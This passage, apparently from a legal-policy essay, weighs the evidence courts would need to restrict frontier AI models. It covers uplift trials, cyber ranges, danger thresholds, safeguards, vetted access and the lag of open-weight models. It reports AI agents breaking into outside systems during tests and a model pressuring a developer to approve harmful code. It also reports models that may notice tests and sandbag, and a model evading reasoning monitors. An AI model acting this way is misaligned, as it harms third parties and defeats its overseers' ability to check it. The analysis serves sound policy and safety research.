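Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure for open-weight models. An assessor has to:

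- specify the threat
- assess the risk that exists without open models
- assess the defences that already exist
- produce evidence of the risk that open models add
- consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Researchers who applied the marginal-risk comparison to misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons found too little research to establish the marginal risk. Models have improved so much that this finding is now out of date, but testers still use the comparison, including for closed models. As *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out, the procedure sets out steps without exact criteria, so a court would still have to decide how much added risk justifies a restriction.

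How much danger a trial shows depends on the baseline. A policy brief summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) suggested comparing open models with closed models or with older technologies. Suppose that 5 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 15 per cent with an open-weight model already in circulation, and 18 per cent with a new model. The success rate with the new model is more than three times the rate with a search engine. But banning the new model would only reduce success from 18 to 15 per cent, because people would switch to the open-weight model.

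A court's baseline should therefore be whatever people could still use once the restriction took effect. An order against one company leaves its rivals' models available, so the baseline should include them. Exclusive control would remove lawful rivals too, so a government defending it could fairly leave them out, but not open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Such models can be very capable. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests leading models, found an open-weight model about as good as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

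A difference in success rates also has to be multiplied by the number of people who would try. If ten people a year attempted the task in the example, the new model would add about one success every three years.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers usually measure uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do, by giving the model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters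 that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants worked alone for up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

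Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a credible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they devised this analysis after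 the trial, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

The models were often wrong about genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos are better than text at showing how to handle cells.

### What a null result can prove

The trial was too small to show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

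This trial would not be enough evidence, whether a government had to prove the danger or a developer had to prove its model safe.

The result also became outdated quickly. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had newer models, and they have released several generations since. If the models of 2025 had clearly helped novices, the result would have stayed relevant for longer, because a court could reasonably assume that stronger models would help at least as much.

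The experiment was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work, so finishing the tasks would not have proved that anyone could make a pathogen. But participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions, whereas a determined attacker could work at all hours for a year. The trial also tested only novices, so it cannot show whether a model helps trained biologists, who can spot its mistakes and ask better questions.

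Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, covers two newer trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Trials based on written plans are quicker and safer to run than laboratory trials. But Hong and colleagues' result suggests that a model's performance on written questions can overstate how much it helps people in the laboratory, so a court should not treat a good written plan as proof that its author could carry it out.

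### Simulated company networks

Hacking is easier to test because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. Testers use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The range requires a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, and the institute estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

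The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's two Astra models took over the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never did.

| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
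|---|---|---|
| Successful models | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 |
| Planted route for the attacker | Yes | No |
| Security controls | Weak | Stronger, following many standard practices |
| Security team responding to attacks | No | No |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and lasted 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Low costs increase the danger because more people could afford to try.

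The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is much better evidence of danger than a high score on a written computer security exam, because the models completed the whole attack.

The Zero Energy test is not evidence of a successful attack on a real, well-defended company, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out its limits. Zero Energy had automated controls, but no staff were watching for intruders. A real security team would have had 15 hours to notice and stop a typical attack. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as attackers already inside, so the test did not show that they could break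 in from the internet.

The models also ran without their usual safeguards, which is the right way to test what someone who stole the weights could do, but does not measure what an ordinary customer could do. To justify restricting public access to GPT-6.2 Astra, a government would need a second test with the safeguards on.

Twelve successes in twelve runs show that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of such a streak. But the model attacked the same network every time, so the runs do not show how many other networks it could take over. Tests on a wider range of targets give some evidence of that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model failed most of 226 challenges based on real systems but solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6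 Sol.

The July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, provides a baseline for marginal risk. Its failures on Zero Energy suggest that the Astra models could do something it could not, although the institute thought Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete the institute's hardest range either. A developer therefore could not easily argue, as Anthropic did in June, that everyone already had the same capability.

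Some evidence about real systems comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. These cases show that models can get into some real systems, but all four came from tests built by one outside partner, and they do not show how often a model would succeed against a well-secured bank or hospital.

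### How developers set danger thresholds

Developers use thresholds to decide when test results call for stronger precautions. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

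In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" that Astra, which it had not yet released, met this threshold. In its system card of 17 November, it stated that both of its newer GPT-6.2 models did meet it. A court should treat these statements differently, because the first shows only that OpenAI lacked proof that Astra was below the threshold. An official who quoted only that statement would be relying on a gap in the evidence.

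The AI Security Institute thought its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating, particularly under the second definition. A challenger might reply that a network with no security team is not well protected. Dismissing the rating altogether would be harder, because the developer and a government tester agreed on it. Companies normally have little to gain by calling their products dangerous, although a rating like this can also advertise a model's capability.

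Biology thresholds depend more on expert judgment. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to making new kinds of weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

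Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The reasons for these judgments would be more useful to a court than the labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, explains that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. If Anthropic described each weakness precisely, an independent laboratory could check whether the next model still had it.

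A company can also change its own thresholds. The CB-2 definition used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic changed it in 2026 to require that a model functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing its experts might have met the old definition and would not meet the new one. If a statute adopted a company's threshold, the company could narrow the law by rewording the threshold.

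Capability thresholds do not measure whether anyone intends to attack, so a government needs separate evidence of intent. For biology, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This supports the claim that capable attackers exist. But those states already employ specialists, so the model's effect on them has to be measured against what their own scientists can do without it, which a trial with undergraduates cannot show.

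### Models that notice a test

A model may behave differently if it notices that someone is testing it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a British test in which Mythos 5 tried to pressure a real software developer into approving harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagreed about why. The models might have had better training, or they might have realised that they were in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

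Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens evidence of safety much more than evidence of danger. If testers confirm that a model took over a network, the model can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model that failed might have deliberately underperformed, and one that behaved well might behave badly when it detects no monitoring. A developer that relies on failed attacks or good behaviour should therefore have to show that it looked for signs of test awareness.

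The government should not be able to dismiss a reassuring test result merely because it suspects that the model was hiding its abilities. If it could, no test could clear a model and a restriction might never end. A court could ask for specific evidence of hiding, such as written reasoning in which the model mentions the test, or a marked improvement when testers change the prompt.

### From test results to a compelling interest

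Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the parties would mostly argue about whether the evidence shows an actual problem. The Zero Energy results probably show one for autonomous hacking, because they come from a government tester, concern named models, and were consistent across runs. An American court that accepted Congress's prediction about TikTok would be unlikely to require a successful attack on a power grid before upholding a restriction.

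The same results provide weaker support for exclusive control. They are reliable evidence that the models can take over an unwatched network from the inside, but only plausible evidence that attackers could disable a defended hospital or power grid. On Alexy's scale, plausible evidence is enough for vetted access but not for exclusive control. The institute plans to separate attacks that start outside the network from those that start inside. If models also succeeded from outside against an active security team, and on several networks, the government could argue that it had reliable evidence of the danger to defended systems.

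The public evidence on biology supports little more than a suspicion that current models would help novices make a weapon. Anthropic's CB-1 classification is a serious warning that could justify disclosure requirements and further testing. But it is the developer's own judgment, and the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from older models. General Comment 34 requires a direct connection between a particular model and the threat, and neither source establishes one.

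A better trial would have three groups, one using the internet alone, one using the best open-weight model, and one using the model the government wanted to restrict. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much danger a restriction could remove. With a harmless virus and enough participants, the trial could be safe and informative, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session, whereas the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and published within three weeks. A government that feared a new biology model might therefore need a temporary restriction while it ran the trial.

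## Evidence on milder measures: safeguards, vetted access and delayed release

Exclusive control of a model is unnecessary if a milder measure deals with the danger well enough, even when tests have shown conclusively that the model is dangerous. In 2026 developers tried several milder measures on their most capable models, and outside testers checked some of the results.

### Filters, monitoring and account action

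A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine several safeguards against dangerous answers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how they work together. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers then check each answer as the model writes it, and in higher-risk cases the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation and blocks the answer if it finds a violation. Suspicious activity can also lead to a review of the user's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional with similar technical questions.

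Account reviews matter because attackers can try again. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Closing the account after three attempts would reduce that to 23 per cent, although the attacker could open a new account unless the company checks identities. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers should catch some of what the model fails to refuse, but a refusal rate alone is weak evidence of safety.

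In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Safeguards also varied widely between systems, and AISI usually attributed the difference to how much effort the company had made, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A government could therefore require every developer to match the strongest safeguards before it considered excluding all but one developer.

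Safeguards burden honest users when they block harmless requests. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, uses 542 prompts written by specialists to test whether models refuse hazardous requests from general users and answer requests that are harmless or close to the boundary. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how quickly two models' scores changed.

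| Model and date | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% |

Within a week, Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless questions while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. Many of its earlier refusals had therefore added no protection that this test could detect. Grok's scores show that safeguards can also weaken after release, so the results of a test at launch can soon be out of date.

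Wrongful refusals can push researchers towards models with fewer safeguards. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher and a colleague asked several models about a method of preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and the colleague, a molecular biologist, rated two of them above an older Claude model that also answered. The test covered only one question, but the refusal delayed an honest user and would not have stopped anyone who could download another model.

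The burden is heavier in computer security, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It aims to block the first two. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Anthropic says such work is distinguished from a crime by who does it and who authorised it, and a filter often cannot determine either from the request alone. Anthropic expects to keep blocking these requests until it can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate.

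Filters on customers' requests do not cover a developer's own experiments. During a hacking evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Exclusive control would not remove this danger, because the sole holder would also have to test its models.

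Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, when testers told it to, Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. Evidence that a monitor worked on one model is therefore not enough to show that it will work on the next.

### Vetted access

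If a filter cannot tell a defender from a criminal, a company can vet users before giving them access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the public. The initial partners built or maintained software that the internet and other essential infrastructure depend on. The programme had about 50 partners after a month and later added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

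Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

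Outsiders have questioned the totals. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to check its claims. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after nearly five months. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent serious. Anthropic had also withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. These problems reduce the measured benefit but do not eliminate it, since independent firms, with some help from Anthropic, had confirmed over a thousand serious flaws by May.

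OpenAI began its own programme in February, which its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes as based on identity and trust. By April it was promising "objective criteria and methods", including strong identity checks, and said it wanted to admit legitimate defenders of all sizes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In May it extended vetted access to biology, offering a model called GPT-Rosalind to vetted developers and US government partners (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

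Admission does not always bring much access. In August OpenAI divided its security programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests that each version answered in testing:

- GPT-5.6 Sol for the public: 1.5 per cent
- GPT-5.6 Sol for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue: 2 per cent
- GPT-5.6-Cyber for the upper tier, Daybreak Red: 95 per cent.

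For this kind of work, joining the lower tier made almost no difference, so a court that counted everyone in the programme as having access would greatly underestimate the burden on defenders. In November, OpenAI restricted its next security model, GPT-6 Cyber, even more tightly, at first offering it only to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen attacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

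If a state adopted a company's vetted-access scheme, the way the scheme chooses users would matter. OpenAI's stated approach uses objective criteria and so resembles a lawful licensing system. Anthropic chose its first partners because their software was important. A company may do that, but a government that did the same would have to explain why it had turned away a smaller firm with equally good security.

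The published results give the number of flaws found, which measures the benefits of access. A court would also need to know how often vetted users misused the models or had their accounts stolen. Without those figures, neither a government nor a developer could show whether vetting had worked.

Withholding a tool also achieves less if others can rebuild it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can rebuild specialised biological models from limited public information. In SecureBio's trials, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78 and 107 per cent across the tasks, in some cases exceeding the published results. If agents can rebuild a dangerous tool this way, vetting who can use the original will not stop others from obtaining it.

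### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the White House's cyber and science offices also asked OpenAI to use vetted access for GPT-5.6, limiting it to a small group of partners while officials worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and told the government who was taking part.

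The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI released the models widely on 9 July, after what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "many changes" and a "collaborative back and forth" with officials (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The company still objected to making such previews the default, because they keep the best tools from defenders and other users.

The preview was a much lighter restriction than the June export order, which led Anthropic to switch off models that people were already using. It shows that a government can obtain a short delay without a ban. It is poor evidence that the delay made anyone safer, because Altman's general description does not show which changes mattered or how much misuse they prevented. OpenAI had also judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below its Critical threshold for hacking, so the preview does not show whether a short delay would be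 enough for a more dangerous model.

### Time for defenders to patch

A delay is most useful if defenders can use it to fix the flaws that a model would expose. The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that nobody has patched yet. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The dashboard quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shows that they had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws across all severities.

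Many of those flaws were still within the 90 days, which partly explains the low number. But the backlog remained when Garrity looked more than three months later. Anthropic then had 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 2,096 more as reported but not confirmed as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421 patches. Even by the higher figure, maintainers had fixed only about 100 flaws a month since May. At that rate, they would need more than a year and a half to fix the flaws already reported to them, not counting new ones.

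Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. People have to confirm each flaw, check whether a fix exists, write a report and design a patch. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code are much quicker, and Anthropic's customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox and Mozilla began fixing them soon after learning of them.

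Faster patching creates work for everyone who uses the software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and its customers had to test and install them. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, which endangers anyone who has not yet installed it.

The useful length of a delay depends on when others will have the same capability. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That is enough time to fix browsers and other software that has well-staffed maintainers, but not to clear the whole backlog of vulnerabilities. A government could get more from the same delay by paying people to check and fix the most important open-source software. It would have to consider that option before claiming that delayed release had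 failed.

Delayed release is less promising for biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Governments could use the delay to prepare vaccines, treatments or better screening of DNA orders, but some of these take years.

### Removing hazardous training data

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can no longer filter requests or close accounts. Users can also retrain the model to remove safeguards added after training. Developers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material.

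In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially hazardous biology from the training data and then trained language models from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The strictest filter used a keyword list and discarded 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged. Filtering with both keywords and classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

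O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about harmless topics that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did badly on these questions but performed as well as before on unrelated subjects. They still substantially resisted learning the missing subject after the researchers retrained them on it for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (small pieces of text), whereas other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps.

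The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The test also used small models and proxy questions, so it does not show whether filtering would stop a much more capable model from working out the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Filtering was less durable in specialised biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examined models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and largely preserved their other abilities. The effect grew with model size, but modest retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance. Filtering also burdens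 virologists, who lose the same abilities that an attacker would.

According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to publish weights. A regulator could accept that reason only if independent testers had tried and failed to restore the capability that filtering was meant to remove. If they succeeded, the regulator would have grounds to stop that model's open release, but not yet grounds for exclusive control, because several developers could still keep similar models on their own servers.

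### Testing, reporting and liability

Outside testing before release can find weaknesses while a developer still has time to fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio received early versions of the model on 26 October. With the biological filters switched off, one version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the filters. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

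Versions with all the public safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so ordinary users were probably never exposed. The test still mattered because an attacker might bypass the filters, or a trusted customer might have them switched off. OpenAI invited this test, and a legal duty would require the same check of developers that do not.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the US review of new models is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models. Critics of wider testing say it would be pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that this is no reason to release a model without safeguards. He would ban models that fail, and enforce the ban through the platforms that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. Testers of an open-weight model would need to remove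 the safeguards first, as an attacker would. The results would help decide whether the developer should publish the weights.

Incident reporting depends on the developer noticing the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents had hacked Hugging Face only a week after it happened. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would not have shortened that delay, so reporting rules need monitoring rules as well. After discovering the hack, OpenAI paused new training for two weeks, improved its monitoring and isolated its tests more strictly. It also built a test modelled on the incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. If OpenAI had kept the incident secret, other developers could not have learned from it.

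The Commerce Department has already accepted security commitments from a developer in place of a ban. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when the department lifted the June export controls, it cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. If the government later sought exclusive control over a similar model, a challenger could cite this agreement as a milder measure that officials had once considered sufficient. The government would then have to show that the agreement had failed or that the new model was more dangerous.

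Liability burdens honest users least, because it leaves the model available and makes the developer pay for harm. It works best for losses that a company can afford. If a developer worth $100 billion caused a loss of $1 trillion, it could pay at most a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the shortfall, but probably not for the largest catastrophes. Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove that a particular model's answer led to an attack, especially if the attacker used several models.

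### When every milder measure has failed

The hardest case would be a model that could help a small group cause an epidemic for which no vaccine or treatment existed. Suppose that skilled testers had bypassed every developer's filters, and that some vetted users had misused the model despite identity checks. Suppose also that delaying release had not helped, because no defence would be ready in time, and that removing hazardous training data had worked only until someone retrained the model. In this case, testing and reporting would have revealed the danger without reducing it, and no company could pay for the harm.

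The government would also need to test these measures together, because a record that showed only how each safeguard failed by itself could make a sound system look useless. In the SecureBio trial, one safeguard failed almost completely, but the filters in front of it still blocked every request.

Even then, the appropriate restriction would depend on why each measure failed. If outsiders could always trick the model, the state could forbid outside access, but several secure laboratories might still hold it. If retraining restored the dangerous ability, the state could forbid publishing the weights. If other people's agents could rebuild the model from published research, limiting it to a single holder would not contain the danger either. The case for exclusive control would be strong only if the capability was hard to reproduce and each additional holder added a serious risk that security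 rules could not remove. A court might treat even a small difference in risk between one holder and three as decisive if millions of lives were at stake, but it would need evidence of that difference.

No public record yet shows such a series of failures for any AI capability. A government that assembled such a record would have to keep it current, because developers change their safeguards often. The share of harmless questions that Opus 5.5 answered rose by almost 20 percentage points in a week, and a filter that failed in one month might work in the next. The evidence for each renewal would therefore have to cover any safeguards introduced since the previous renewal.

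## Field evidence on how capabilities spread and what control costs

Exclusive control of a capability protects the public only while nobody else can get it. A government defending such control therefore has to show how long exclusivity would last, what the public would lose in the meantime, and why the chosen holder would be safer than the developers it replaced. Researchers can't run a trial on these points, so they have to rely on observation, which can establish that something happened and when, but is much weaker evidence of what would have happened under another policy.

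### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the spread of AI capabilities as a lag in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open model to when the open model's weights were published. By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

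Other groups use different tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and lists its findings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It has a separate index for hacking, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used to rank GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro across five subjects, including hacking and mathematics. Its British counterpart tested hacking alone in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

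| Measured by | Ability | Open models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Leading models | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests can greatly change the measured lag, and so can the definition of the lag. DeepSeek's model was only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected. CAISI (2026), which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public, found a lag of eight months. A court should prefer tests chosen as CAISI chose them, because a developer can pick benchmarks that suit its model. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, defines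 the lag as the whole gap that an open release closes, so one of its data points puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind, although the model itself was closer to the frontier than that.

These estimates compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A state that took control of a capability when a laboratory first developed it could therefore have more time than the published lag before open models caught up.

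Hacking ability also differs widely by skill, which a single figure does not show. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the developer's scores from August. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, slightly higher than Mythos 5's 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent. If those scores are right, reserving the ability to find flaws for one holder would have been pointless by August, but reserving the ability to exploit them might still have achieved something.

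Tests of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 show how quickly part of that second ability is spreading. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model never made a target run an attacker's code in 41 attempts, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish in April. The assessment came out in July, so an open-weight developer had matched that result, though less reliably, within about four months.

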